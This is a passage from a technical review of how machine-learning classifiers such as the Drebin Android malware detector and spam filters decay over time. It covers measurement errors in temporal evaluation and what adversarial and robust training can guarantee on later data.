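Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) did this for Drebin, the Android malware detector, in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*. Their data contained 116,993 legitimate and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained Drebin on the apps from 2014 and tested it on those from 2015 and 2016. Each of the 465,608 features records whether an app has some property, such as a web address in its code. Drebin adds the weights of the features present in an app and labels it as malware if the total is zero or more.

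The average score of legitimate apps stayed roughly the same throughout the test years. The average score of malware fell towards zero and turned negative after ten months, so by then the detector scored the typical malicious app as harmless.

To find the features responsible, Angioni and colleagues calculated the share of malware that had each feature in each month and fitted a straight line through the monthly shares. They multiplied the line's slope by the feature's weight to get what they call T-stability, an estimate of how fast the feature is raising or lowering the average malware score. A feature can lower the score in two ways. The address www.google.com had a weight of −0.44, because in training it was a sign of a legitimate app, and it was becoming more common in malware, with a slope of 0.049. An instruction to notify the app when the user unlocks the phone had a weight of 0.80,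 as a sign of malware, and was becoming less common in malware, with a slope of −0.026. Both products are about −0.021, so the two features lowered the score at about the same rate.

Roughly 100 features accounted for most of the estimated decline, and the rest had products close to zero. Angioni and colleagues calculated the products from the 2014 training data, so the estimate projects an existing trend forward rather than directly accounting for the errors in 2015 and 2016. They acknowledge that the measure may not reflect the real drift in Android apps.

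They suggest that malware authors were adding harmless-looking features and dropping suspicious ones. But some of the listed features, including advertising components and a link for clicks on adverts, may have changed for a more ordinary reason. Developers of all kinds adopt and abandon such features as advertising companies come and go.

The proposed remedy, SVM-CB, retrains the detector on the 2014 data with a cap on the weights of the 100 most harmful features. One version has a loose cap, which allows weights between −0.8 and 0.8, and the other has a tight cap, which allows weights between −0.2 and 0.2. The unmodified detector caught 76.4 per cent of malware at the start, 28.8 per cent in month 16 and 45.3 per cent in month 21. The loose-cap version started at 69.4 per cent and had fallen to 43.2 per cent by month 22. The tight-cap version also started below 70 per cent, then stayed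 mostly between 50 and 60 per cent before dropping to 35.8 per cent in month 22.

The capped detectors performed worse at first but declined more slowly. By another measure, the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 5 per cent, they overtook the original only shortly before the tenth month, so an operator who retrained twice a year would have done better with the original. In month 22, the tightly capped detector's recall was lower than the original's had been a month earlier, which makes it doubtful that the protection lasts.

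It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the caps. Angioni and colleagues list weights for 20 harmful features, and only two of those weights exceeded 0.8 in the original detector, so the loose cap should have changed little unless the other 80 features had larger weights. Yet initial recall fell by 7 points. The original detector was trained with a penalty on large weights, while the capped versions were trained without one and stopped after a fixed 2,000 steps. This difference could itself have changed how their performance decayed. The study did not include a detector trained like the capped versions but without caps, which would have settled the question.

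Still, the idea fits the adaptation bound well. Capping weights rules out some classifiers, including those that rely heavily on unstable features. With fewer classifiers to compare, the distance between the periods can only shrink or stay the same. However, the cap also raises the error at the start and may raise λ.

### When the model changes the data

The drift discussed so far does not depend on the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the case where the model in use affects later data. In their example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges higher interest to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

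A small calculation, adapted from a coin-flipping example in the paper, shows the effect of retraining. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group of borrowers would default without any influence from the bank, and that the true rate rises 1 point above that for every 10 points by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50 per cent. A model trained on the original data predicts 70 per cent, but once the bank uses it, 72 per cent default. After retraining, the model predicts 72 per cent and 72.2 per cent default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at about 72.2 per cent.

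Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. They call the model with the lowest loss, once its effects on the data are taken into account, performatively optimal, and this may be a different model. In the example, the optimal prediction is 75 per cent, which would lead 72.5 per cent of the risky borrowers to default. The prediction would be slightly wrong, but the more extreme default rates would make individual outcomes easier to predict, and the bank's average squared error would fall from 0.2006 to 0.2000. This improvement would harm borrowers, because the bank would achieve it by making more of the risky ones default.

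Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a stable model only if each change in the model shifts the data little enough. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by ε, the most that the distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. The guarantee also depends on γ, the minimum curvature of the loss, and β, the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit change in the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between two models by at most εβ/γ. The models converge on a single stable one if this factor is below 1, but may never settle otherwise.

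In an extreme example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, though a constant prediction of one half would be best. Dalvi and colleagues simulated spammers who produced a similar cycle by dropping and readopting innocent words as the filter was retrained.

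*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the data respond strongly to the model, a single stable model may not exist or may be intractable to compute. It instead uses online algorithms that keep their running loss close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. These algorithms reach a form of stability however the data respond.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. Under this assumption, a model that nobody retrains would shift its data once, after it goes live, and its performance would drop but not keep falling. In practice, people take time to react. Parents have to learn that a school counts books before they buy any, and spammers have to discover which messages get through. A single shift spread over several months of such learning would look like gradual decay,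 but it would end once everyone had adapted.

### What a model fixed in advance could resist

The definition of λ also sets a lower limit on error. Because λ is the smallest total error that one filter can achieve in two periods, every filter's error rates in January and December must add up to at least λ. If λ is 20 points, a filter that errs on 3 per cent of January's mail must err on at least 17 per cent of December's, however it was trained. A filter that balanced the two months could err on 10 per cent in each, but no filter of that type could have a low error rate in both. Retraining avoids this limit because the provider can use one filter in January and a different one in December.

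A fixed model can therefore resist a change only if a single classifier would work both before and after it, and if the training data or the designer's assumptions favour that classifier. Features that have already begun to become less predictive before training meet both conditions, at least for a while. If a feature becomes less predictive only after training, the training data show no trend, but a designer who knows that the feature is easy to fake can still limit its weight. A new scam may meet the first condition but not the second.

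Feedback may be the most promising case, because people are responding to the classifier itself, so its designer can try to predict what they will do. Hardt and colleagues proved that when the designer knows what each change would cost the people being classified, and those costs have a suitably simple structure, an efficient algorithm can find a classifier that performs close to the best possible when people game it. They tested the approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost model to simulate the spammers' responses rather than following real spammers over time. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were considerably wrong and people gamed only a little.

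## How performance on future periods is measured and mismeasured

To test whether a training method slows decay, a researcher has to build the classifier using only information available on the day it went into use. A time split keeps later examples out of the training set, but later information can still leak in through dates, labels, settings and pretrained components. Researchers make other errors when they reduce results from many periods to one score. One of these mistakes has raised a malware detector's measured detection rate by 19 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between training methods.

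### Choosing the examples

Kan and colleagues set three constraints on tests of malware detectors and enforce them with their TESSERACT software. The first, the time split, applies to everything learned from data, including the choice of features. Drebin has more than two million features in their dataset, and they kept the 10,000 with the largest weights in a detector trained on 2014 apps alone. If they had ranked the features on all five years, they would have kept some that became useful only later.

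A time split also depends on correct dates. Researchers, including Kan and colleagues, often date an Android app by the build date recorded in its code. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, object that attackers can change this date, that Android's standard tools have left it out by default since 2016, and that old malware comes back into circulation years after it was built. Kan and colleagues checked 25,000 of their apps and found that the build date always matched the date when VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on submitted files, first received the app. But for apps from 2021 to 2023, Chow and colleagues found that VirusTotal's dates were a poor guide to when an app reached the Google Play store. For malware published in 2023, VirusTotal's dates matched the store's no better than random later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend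 using the store's upload date, which is closest to when users first encounter the app.

The second constraint is that malware and harmless apps must come from the same periods. Suppose all the malware dates from 2012 and all the harmless apps from 2016. A command that Android introduced in 2015 then looks like a sign of a harmless app, and the detector learns to tell old apps from new ones. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) reports that this kind of mismatch significantly raised detectors' scores. A mismatch can also lower scores. In Kan and colleagues' test, it reduced Drebin's F-measure from 0.47 to 0.30 and hardly affected the neural network.

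A mismatch in where the apps come from has the same effect as a mismatch in time. When Chow and colleagues took malware and harmless apps from different stores, the Drebin classifier scored 0.90 on test apps collected the same way, but 0.08 when they swapped the two stores in the test set.

The third constraint is that the test data must contain a realistic proportion of malware. Suppose a filter always catches 90 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate mail, and it receives 10,000 messages.

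| Spam messages | Spam caught | Legitimate messages marked | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | 0.62 |

Label shift alone lowers the F-measure by a third here. A researcher who tests a filter on data that is half spam, when the true share is 1 per cent, will therefore overstate the filter's value. If the share of spam drifts from period to period, the drift will look like decay in the filter.

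Kan and colleagues set the malware share at about 10 per cent because estimates for Android ranged from 6 per cent, in one company's data, to 16 per cent, in a large public collection of apps. They let the share vary between 8 and 12 per cent from month to month. Over that range, the F-measure of the example filter would vary between 0.89 and 0.91.

In a test on apps from 2021 to 2023, Chow and colleagues kept the amount of malware fixed and added harmless apps until malware's share of the data fell from 42 to 10 per cent. Drebin's average score dropped from 0.59 to 0.43. Adding harmless apps to the test data can lower precision by producing more false positives, but this may not explain the whole drop, because the training data changed too.

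Together, the three constraints remove most of the apparent success of well-known detectors. Drebin and the neural network each scored 0.98 with cross-validation and 90 per cent malware in both training and test data, but 0.47 and 0.36 respectively under all three constraints. Later studies have adopted the constraints, including *REPLICANT*, which examined adversarial training.

### Labels that nobody had yet

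A time split can still give the classifier information from the future if the training labels are newer than the training examples. Antivirus companies often miss a new malicious program at first and correct the verdict later. A researcher who downloads all the verdicts years later trains the classifier on corrections that nobody had at the time.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, evaluated a malware detector on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. They retrained the detector every week and tested it on the following week's programs. For the final labels, they used scans made at least eight months after a program first appeared. Among programs scanned more than once, 30 per cent gained at least five detections between their first and last scans, and only 0.25 per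 cent lost that many.

When trained on the labels available at the time, the detector caught 72 per cent of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. When trained on the final labels, it caught 91 per cent. Cross-validation, which ignores time order, gave a figure only one point higher, so ordering the examples by time removed almost none of the inflation. The order probably mattered so little because the detector was retrained weekly, which kept test programs from being much newer than training programs; it matters far more for a detector that goes years without an update.

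Kan and colleagues trusted their labels because Miller and colleagues had found that VirusTotal's verdicts settle within a year. The test labels are therefore dependable, but a detector trained at the end of 2014 would not have had settled labels for apps from that autumn, so even their realistic figures may be slightly too high at the start. The problem matters less when comparing adversarial with standard training on identical labels. It matters most for retraining, which depends on the newest and therefore least reliable labels.

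Estimates of the labeling delay vary. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a threat appears, while *SEED* (2026) cites evidence of delays of weeks to several months and tests waits of one, three and eleven months before storing new examples for reuse in training. *ActDroid* (2024) includes the delay in its evaluation through "delayed progressive validation", in which a detector first classifies each app and can learn from its label only after a set time.

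In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes estimated how the wait for labels affects users. They counted each malicious app once for every period in which the detector still missed it, and called the total "exposure". Limits on how many apps analysts could label, and the resulting queues, raised exposure by about half on average.

The rule for labelling apps as malware can create or conceal decay. Researchers usually label an app as malware if some minimum number of antivirus products flag it, and discard apps with fewer flags. A minimum of four removes more than 56 per cent of the flagged apps in AndroZoo, the public collection that most Android studies use. Chow and colleagues rebuilt one dataset with different minimums and tested HCC, a detector that also learns from malware families. Over the dataset's last 18 months, HCC's average F-measure was 0.84 with the original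 minimum of 15 flags, 0.79 with a minimum of four and 0.68 with a minimum of two. Apps that many products flag are easier to recognise. A plot of app features in *LAMDA* (2025) shows them further from harmless apps. A high minimum can therefore hide decay by excluding the malware on which performance decays most.

### Settings and thresholds

Every training method has settings, such as the strength of the penalty on complexity or the size of the perturbation set. A researcher who chooses them by their results on the test years gives the classifier information from the future. Choosing them on a random sample of the training data avoids this, but favours settings that work well on the period the classifier was trained on. It is better to hold back the newest part of the training data, train on the older part, and keep the settings that do best on the newer part. The gap between the two parts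 then resembles the gap between training and use.

Kan and colleagues used held-back data to choose the proportion of malware in the training data. They held back the last four months of 2014, trained on the earlier months with many different proportions, and then retrained on the full year with the proportion that performed best on the held-back months. For Drebin this was 55 per cent, although only about 10 per cent of the test data was malware. Drebin's average F-measure rose from 0.61 to 0.64 over the next two years, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 over four years. The neural network's improvement lasted better, and its four-year average rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Four months of held-back data can apparently be used to choose settings for the next year or two, but whether those settings still suit the third or fourth year is partly luck.

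The threshold is also a setting, and a threshold that marks 1 per cent of January's legitimate mail as spam may mark a larger share in December. In the tests by Kan and colleagues, the unmodified Drebin raised 596 false alarms in the first two test years and 2,605 in the next two. False alarms more than quadrupled while the number of harmless apps about doubled, so the false-positive rate roughly doubled.

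A researcher can keep the old threshold or reset it in each test period. Keeping it shows what users would have experienced, as long as the researcher reports each period's false-positive rate next to the recall. Resetting it to give a false-positive rate of exactly 1 per cent shows how well the classifier still ranks spam above legitimate mail, but requires labels from the test period, which an operator wouldn't have. The reset threshold is also imprecise in small samples. With 500 legitimate messages in a month, it depends on the five highest-scoring ones.

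### One score for many periods

Testing month by month produces a curve. Kan and colleagues summarise it by the area under time, or AUT. If P(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2.

Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores, so the formula gives the average height of the curve. A classifier with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1. P can be any metric that ranges from 0 to 1, and the AUT depends on which one the researcher uses.

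Suppose that two models have these F-measures over four periods:

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Loss | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.725 |

Model B loses half as much as model A, but its AUT over the four periods is lower because it starts lower. The ranking therefore depends on whether the models are judged by level or by slope. It also depends on the length of the test. If each model kept declining at its own rate, their AUTs would be equal after five periods, and B's would be higher after six.

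The ranking of real detectors can also change with the length of the test. Over the first 24 months, the neural network tested by Kan and colleagues had an AUT of 0.64, and Drebin had 0.61. Over 48 months, the neural network had 0.49 and Drebin had 0.50. An earlier version of the study, with a shorter test, suggested that deep learning resists decay better than older methods, but Kan and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim after extending the data. Decay can also go undetected in a short test. A detector of malicious PDF files kept an AUT of 0.97, but it was tested for only ten weeks.

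Slope alone is also a poor summary, because a useless detector can show no decay. A detector that marks every app as malware has a recall of 100 per cent in every month and, if 10 per cent of apps are malware each month, a constant F-measure of 0.18. A report should therefore give the whole curve, or at least the starting score, the AUT and the loss.

AUT gives nearly every period the same weight, so periods with few samples can have too much influence. The dataset used by Kan and colleagues contains only 75 apps from December 2016, compared with about 5,500 a month in 2017 and 2018. If a tenth of those 75 are malware, one missed app changes that month's recall by about 13 percentage points. Longer periods would reduce this noise but would also blur any sudden drop.

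### Luck in the start date

A test with a single time split measures decay over one stretch of history, so its result may be skewed by an unusually informative training year or unusually calm months afterward. Chow and colleagues call this error temporal luck. To measure it, they used the same 259,230 apps as Kan and colleagues, trained detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the year after. The table gives the 12-month AUT for three of the five detectors, including MalScan, which represents an app as a graph of the calls within its code.

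| Detector | 2014, tested on 2015 | 2015, tested on 2016 | 2016, tested on 2017 | 2017, tested on 2018 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Neural network on Drebin's features | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

A researcher who started with the 2017 apps would have ranked MalScan first of the three detectors, but starting with any other apps would have put it last. In a second dataset, MalScan again had by far its best result in the final year, while another detector, RAMDA, fell from 0.77 to 0.59, its worst result.

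Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT across successive start dates. Of the 42 Android datasets in their survey, researchers had tested only seven on more than one time split.

The mean is an improvement, but four start dates are still very few. Drebin leads the neural network by 0.02 on average, but the difference varies so much from year to year that the standard error of that average is also about 0.02, so the lead could easily be chance. Even that standard error is calculated as if the four results were independent, although the 2015 apps, for instance, are test data for the first split and training data for the second.

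Monthly results from one trained model are even more closely related. A malware campaign that begins in March is often still running in April, so a detector that misses it scores badly in both months. If the scores of neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further month, 48 monthly scores determine the average about as precisely as five independent scores would. Neither testing more apps each month nor repeating the training with new random seeds helps with this. Botacin and Gomes averaged ten runs of every experiment, which reduces the effect of randomness in sampling and training, but all ten runs covered the same historical period.

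The most useful way to compare two training methods is to run both from every start date and look at the difference each time. Good and bad years then affect both methods, so much of the luck cancels out. If adversarial training did better from all four start dates, that would be encouraging but not conclusive. With two equally good methods, this would happen by chance one time in 16, even if the four comparisons were independent.

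### Models that have already seen the future

Pretrained models can leak future information into a test even when all three constraints are met. Suppose a researcher takes a language model pretrained on web text up to 2024, trains it further on labelled mail from 2019, and tests it on mail from 2020 to 2023. The labelled training messages are all older than the test messages, but the pretraining text includes material written during the test years. That material includes the vocabulary of the pandemic, for example, so the model may recognise a vaccine scam using information that was not available to any filter built in 2019.

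The model's pretraining text may also contain the test answers. If the test messages are public, the text could include copies of them, or a web page that quotes a scam to warn people about it. Removing exact copies would still leave pages of the second kind, and the model would still have learned the later period's vocabulary.

Leakage of this kind makes decay look slower than it would have been in actual use. Guo and colleagues suspected that it affected GPT-3.5's results on investor posts. When adversarial and standard training start from the same pretrained model, both benefit from the leak, so it need not favour either. The leak may still hide a real difference between them, because it leaves less decay for adversarial training to prevent. If they start from different pretrained models, the comparison may only show which model was pretrained on newer text.

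The simplest safeguard against leakage is to use a model whose pretraining text ends before the first test period. If no such model exists, the researcher can test on periods after the pretraining text ends. A score that holds steady up to that date and then starts to fall suggests that leakage had inflated the earlier results, though a real change in the data at the same time would look similar.

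### Controls for a test of robust training

A comparison that avoids all these errors can still credit adversarial training with gains that have another cause.

The standard model's settings should be tuned as carefully as the robust model's. Researchers who propose a robust method typically try several sizes of perturbation set. If they run the standard method only once, with a default penalty, the extra attempts may explain the robust method's lead. Changing the proportion of malware in the training data alone raised Drebin's two-year average by more than 0.03, so a lead of that size over an untuned detector would be weak evidence that robust training helps. Both methods should have the same features, training examples, held-back months and number of attempts. The standard model should also include a penalty on complexity, because limiting a model's dependence on a few features can help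 against drift even without a simulated attacker. The study of capped weights in Drebin lacked such a control, so its result is hard to interpret.

Both methods should also be compared at the same false-positive rate. In malware detection, adversarial training often alters only the malware, which can lead a detector to call more apps malicious. Its recall then stays higher in later years, but so does its number of false alarms. Standard training can produce the same pattern. With 55 per cent malware in its training data, Drebin's average recall over four years rose from 0.39 to 0.54, while its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. Judged by recall alone, this would have looked like a large gain in durability.

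A shared upper limit on the false-positive rate is not quite enough to compare detectors fairly. Botacin and Gomes discarded every classifier with a rate above 1 per cent, but under such a rule one detector can run at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.9. It is better to set both detectors' thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on the newest held-back data, keep the thresholds fixed, and report how far each detector's rate moves afterwards. Comparing recall at an equal false-positive rate within each test period then shows whether any advantage comes from better separation of the classes.

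A third comparison is with a retrained baseline, because an operator who worries about decay can usually update the model. When Kan and colleagues retrained every month on all the new apps, the four-year AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for the neural network. This required labels for 201,490 apps, or about 138 a day, and they cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 a day by hand. A fair baseline should use a realistic number of labels and assume a realistic delay. With active learning, which requests labels only for the apps the detector is least sure of, 1,993 labels over the four years raised Drebin's AUT to 0.63. Robust training that gained less than that might be worthwhile mainly for an operator who can't obtain new labels.

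The last control is a reference model trained on labelled examples from the test period, separate from those it is tested on. Nobody could have used such a model at the time, but like the freshly trained models of Iovine and colleagues, it separates the loss caused by ageing from the loss caused by harder data, and so shows how much of the loss is avoidable. Suppose that in the fourth year standard training scores 0.50, adversarial training 0.53 and the reference model 0.80. Adversarial training has then recovered a tenth of the avoidable loss. If the reference model scored only 0.55, the same gain would be three fifths of the avoidable loss. The reference model should have as many training examples as the others, so that its advantage comes from newer data rather than more data.

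Cross-validation can roughly estimate how a detector would perform without drift, because it trains on examples from every period, though it is misleading as a forecast. Kan and colleagues treat it as an upper estimate. Drebin's F-measure was 0.85 under cross-validation, compared with averages of 0.79 with monthly retraining and 0.50 without retraining. By this measure, monthly retraining recovered about five sixths of the F-measure Drebin lost without it, though the cross-validated detector also had more training data than one trained on 2014 alone.

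## What robust and game-theoretic training guarantee on later data

Adversarial training gives an upper limit on future loss before any future data exist. The limit applies only if later data differ from the training data in ways the designer allowed for, so its usefulness depends on how well the perturbation set matches the drift.

Where standard training averages the loss on each example as it stands, adversarial training averages the highest loss that an allowed alteration can cause:

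minimise over w: the average, over all examples (x, y), of [the maximum, over δ in S, of loss(w; x + δ, y)].

Here w stands for the classifier's weights, x for an input, y for its label, δ for an alteration and S for the perturbation set. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the learner minimises a quantity that an imagined opponent maximises.

A neural network allows too many alterations to try them all, so the training procedure uses gradients to search for harmful ones. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature increases. The procedure changes a training example slightly in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result falls outside S, moves it to the nearest point in S. After several such steps, it adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered example. It then repeats the search, because the new weights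 are vulnerable to different alterations. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, credit this form of adversarial training to Madry and colleagues (2018). They illustrate the need for it with a simple gradient attack that cut a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99 to 62 per cent, although a person could still read the altered digit in their example.

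### When the limit holds

Suppose that December's mail consists of January's training messages, each altered in some way that S allows and each with its old label. The loss on a December message cannot exceed the maximum for the January message it came from, because the maximum covers every allowed alteration. Averaging over all the messages gives

average loss in December ≤ worst-case average loss in training.

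The limit holds no matter who altered the messages or why, so it covers natural drift as well as evasion, provided the changes stay within S. If December's messages are altered versions of other messages from January's distribution rather than of the training messages, the limit needs an allowance for sampling error.

Much real drift breaks these conditions. A new scam is not a slightly altered copy of any January message. Under label shift, the classes occur in different proportions than in training, so the average loss weights them differently. Under concept shift, an unaltered message can need a different label, and the limit does not apply to the loss on that message.

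The guarantee also depends on finding the worst alteration in S. Rios Insua and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable for moderate to large networks in mainstream tasks. A gradient search may miss it. The loss measured during training is then lower than the true maximum, and December's loss can exceed that measured loss even if every alteration stays within S.

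Even when it holds, the limit applies only to the robust model and doesn't show that a standard model would have done worse. A larger set covers more possible futures but raises the limit. If the set were large enough to turn any message into any other, the limit would be no better than guessing.

Distributionally robust optimisation is a more general method that assumes a limit on how much the distribution as a whole changes. The designer chooses a distance measure between distributions and a radius, then trains the classifier to minimise its expected loss under the worst distribution within that radius of the training distribution. If December's distribution lies within the radius, the classifier's expected loss in December is at most this worst-case loss.

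The drift that the method protects against depends on how distance between distributions is measured. If the distance is the furthest that any message has to move, the method amounts to adversarial training. If it is the average distance that messages have to move, the worst-case distribution may contain a few heavily altered messages among many unaltered ones, as when one group of spammers rewrites its templates.

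Other distances let only the frequency of each message change, which can cover label shift. Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of spam and marks 1 per cent of legitimate mail as spam. Its error rate is 5.5 per cent when half the mail is spam. If the set allows the share of spam to rise to 70 per cent, the worst-case error rate is 7.3 per cent. But changing the frequencies of January's messages cannot introduce words that were absent from January's mail.

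### Robust training as a penalty on weights

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact worst case. Suppose the classifier is a spam filter, with spam labeled +1 and legitimate mail labeled −1. It scores a message by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The margin is this score multiplied by the label. A positive margin means the message is classified correctly, and the larger the margin, the more the message can be altered before it is misclassified.

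Let S allow every feature to change by up to e. For a spam message, the most harmful alteration lowers each feature with a positive weight by e and raises each feature with a negative weight by e. Every feature then takes e times the absolute value of its weight off the margin, so

worst-case margin = margin − e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The margin for legitimate mail falls by the same amount under the opposite changes. This reduction depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every message. Robust training is therefore equivalent to training on the unaltered messages with a penalty on large weights, a form of regularisation. If S instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered messages, the margin falls by e times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

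This term differs slightly from an ordinary penalty because it is part of each message's loss. The hinge loss, for example, is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin exceeds 1. A message whose margin stays above 1 after the reduction adds nothing to the total, however large the weights are.

A different opponent gives an exact match with an ordinary penalty. The relation between robustness and penalties in classifiers that use the hinge loss is the subject of *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). Suppose that the opponent has a fixed budget B to divide among all the training messages, and that changing a message's features by up to b costs b. Each unit of the budget can add at most the sum of the absolute weights to the total loss, and adds exactly that much when spent on a message whose margin is already below 1. If no linear filter can sort the training mail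 perfectly, such a message always exists, and

worst-case total loss = ordinary total loss + B × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The right-hand side is standard training with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights (the L1 penalty, or lasso). Practitioners who use this penalty to avoid overfitting are therefore already training against this opponent.

The fair baseline for a robust linear classifier is therefore standard training with the penalty that corresponds to the perturbation set. This correspondence is looser for neural networks, because the effect of a perturbation depends on the input as well as the weights.

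### An example with two features

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, which average 1 and 2 for spam and −1 and −2 for legitimate mail. Each feature varies around its average with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Half the mail is spam.

The best weights for January are proportional to the averages, (1, 2). With these weights, spam scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The filter misses a spam message when noise lowers the score by more than 2.24 standard deviations, which happens 1.3 per cent of the time.

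If S allows each feature to change by up to 0.9, the worst-case averages for spam shrink to 0.1 and 1.1, so the robust weights are proportional to (0.1, 1.1). This change removes 90 per cent of the first feature's signal but only 45 per cent of the second's, so the robust filter relies almost entirely on the second. A designer who expects the second feature to lose all its signal would instead choose (1, 0), which ignores that feature.

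| Weights | January | Both features weaken by 0.9 | Second feature loses its signal | First feature loses its signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1, 2) | 1.3% | 15.2% | 32.7% | 3.7% |
| Robust to uniform change (0.1, 1.1) | 1.9% | 13.5% | 46.4% | 2.3% |
| Robust to loss of the second feature (1, 0) | 15.9% | 46.0% | 15.9% | 50.0% |

When both features weaken by 0.9, the drift is exactly the worst case in S. For any change within S, the uniformly robust filter's error is at most 13.5 per cent, while the standard filter's can reach 15.2 per cent. Even when the set matches the drift exactly, robust training lowers the error by only 1.7 points, because most of the lost accuracy comes from signal that is no longer in the data, which no weights can recover.

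The uniformly robust filter starts with a slightly higher error rate than the standard filter, but its error rate rises more slowly. If both features weaken gradually, the robust filter has the higher error rate until each has weakened by about 0.6, and the lower one after that. If they weaken at a steady rate, by 0.9 over a year, the robust filter overtakes the standard one after eight months, so a six-month test would favour standard training.

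The last two columns fall outside the limit, because losing a signal of 1 or 2 is a change of more than 0.9. Robust training happens to help when the first feature fails, because the robust filter hardly uses that feature. When the second feature fails, the robust filter does little better than chance, so preparing for one kind of drift has made it much more vulnerable to another.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If S limited the straight-line distance a message could move, the robust weights here would be (1, 2), the same as the standard ones, because the worst alteration would lower the average score by the same number of standard deviations whatever the weights. With the uniform set, the robust weights differ from the unpenalised ones, but given enough training data, logistic regression with an L1 penalty of the right strength would give weights in the same proportion,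 0.1 to 1.1. So robust training of this kind offers no advantage over a standard method whose penalty the designer has tuned for the same drift.

### Deleting features

Features that a classifier relies on can disappear after training, as when words go out of use or sensors fail. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of *hurricane*, a word that may be a strong sign of spam in the training data but absent from later mail. They modelled this as a zero-sum game, in which the learner loses whatever the opponent gains. The opponent can delete up to K features from each example by setting them to zero, and it chooses the features whose removal does the most harm.

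The worst choice is easy to find. For each feature, multiply the label by the weight and by the feature's value to get its contribution to the margin. The opponent deletes the K largest contributions, so the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − margin + the sum of the K largest contributions).

Suppose four words in a spam message contribute 1.5, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, for a margin of 2.5. Deleting the strongest word leaves a margin of 1.0, and deleting the two strongest leaves 0.2, which gives a hinge loss of 0.8. If the four words contributed 0.625 each, the margin would also be 2.5, but deleting any two would leave a margin of 1.25 and a loss of zero. Training against this opponent therefore favours filters that spread their weight over many words.

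Uniform changes tend to have the opposite effect. They reduce the margin by the sum of absolute weights, which favours a few strong features, as in the two-feature example. If one feature in that example will lose its signal but the designer doesn't know which, the weights (2, 1) give the best protection. Their error is 18.6 per cent whichever feature loses its signal, but they raise January's error from 1.3 to 3.7 per cent.

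The error also depends on how a feature is deleted. In the table, the second feature loses its signal but keeps its noise, which raises the error of any filter that still uses it. If the feature were set to zero, the noise would vanish too, and all three filters would have an error of 15.9 per cent. The model of Globerson and Roweis fits a word that disappears from the mail. The table is closer to a word that becomes equally common in spam and legitimate mail.

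Their method solves the worst case exactly, unlike a gradient search in a neural network. They rewrite the opponent's choice so that the whole game becomes a single quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. However, with n examples and d features, the program has on the order of n × d variables, compared with n + d for the standard method. They considered it feasible for about a thousand examples and features.

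In a simulation with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest, that feature was deleted from a growing share of the test examples. The standard classifier's error rose with the share, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. The test favours the robust method because that method allowed for one deletion per example, and no test example had more than one.

The opponent is also more hostile than most drift. In a test with handwritten digits, it could delete 50 pixels from each image, and it picked the ones that made a five look as much as possible like a three. A failing camera loses pixels regardless of the digit. Globerson and Roweis therefore considered a milder opponent that has to delete the same features from every example. This seems a better model of a word that falls out of use, but they found no efficient way to solve this version of the problem.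 They could only check every possible set of deleted features, and their experiments often needed sets of around ten. With 1,000 features, there are more than 10²³ sets of ten.

Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, study a similar problem in which some features are missing or corrupted once the classifier is in use. They solve an approximate version by linear programming and prove statistical bounds on the classifier's risk, which is its expected loss on new examples.

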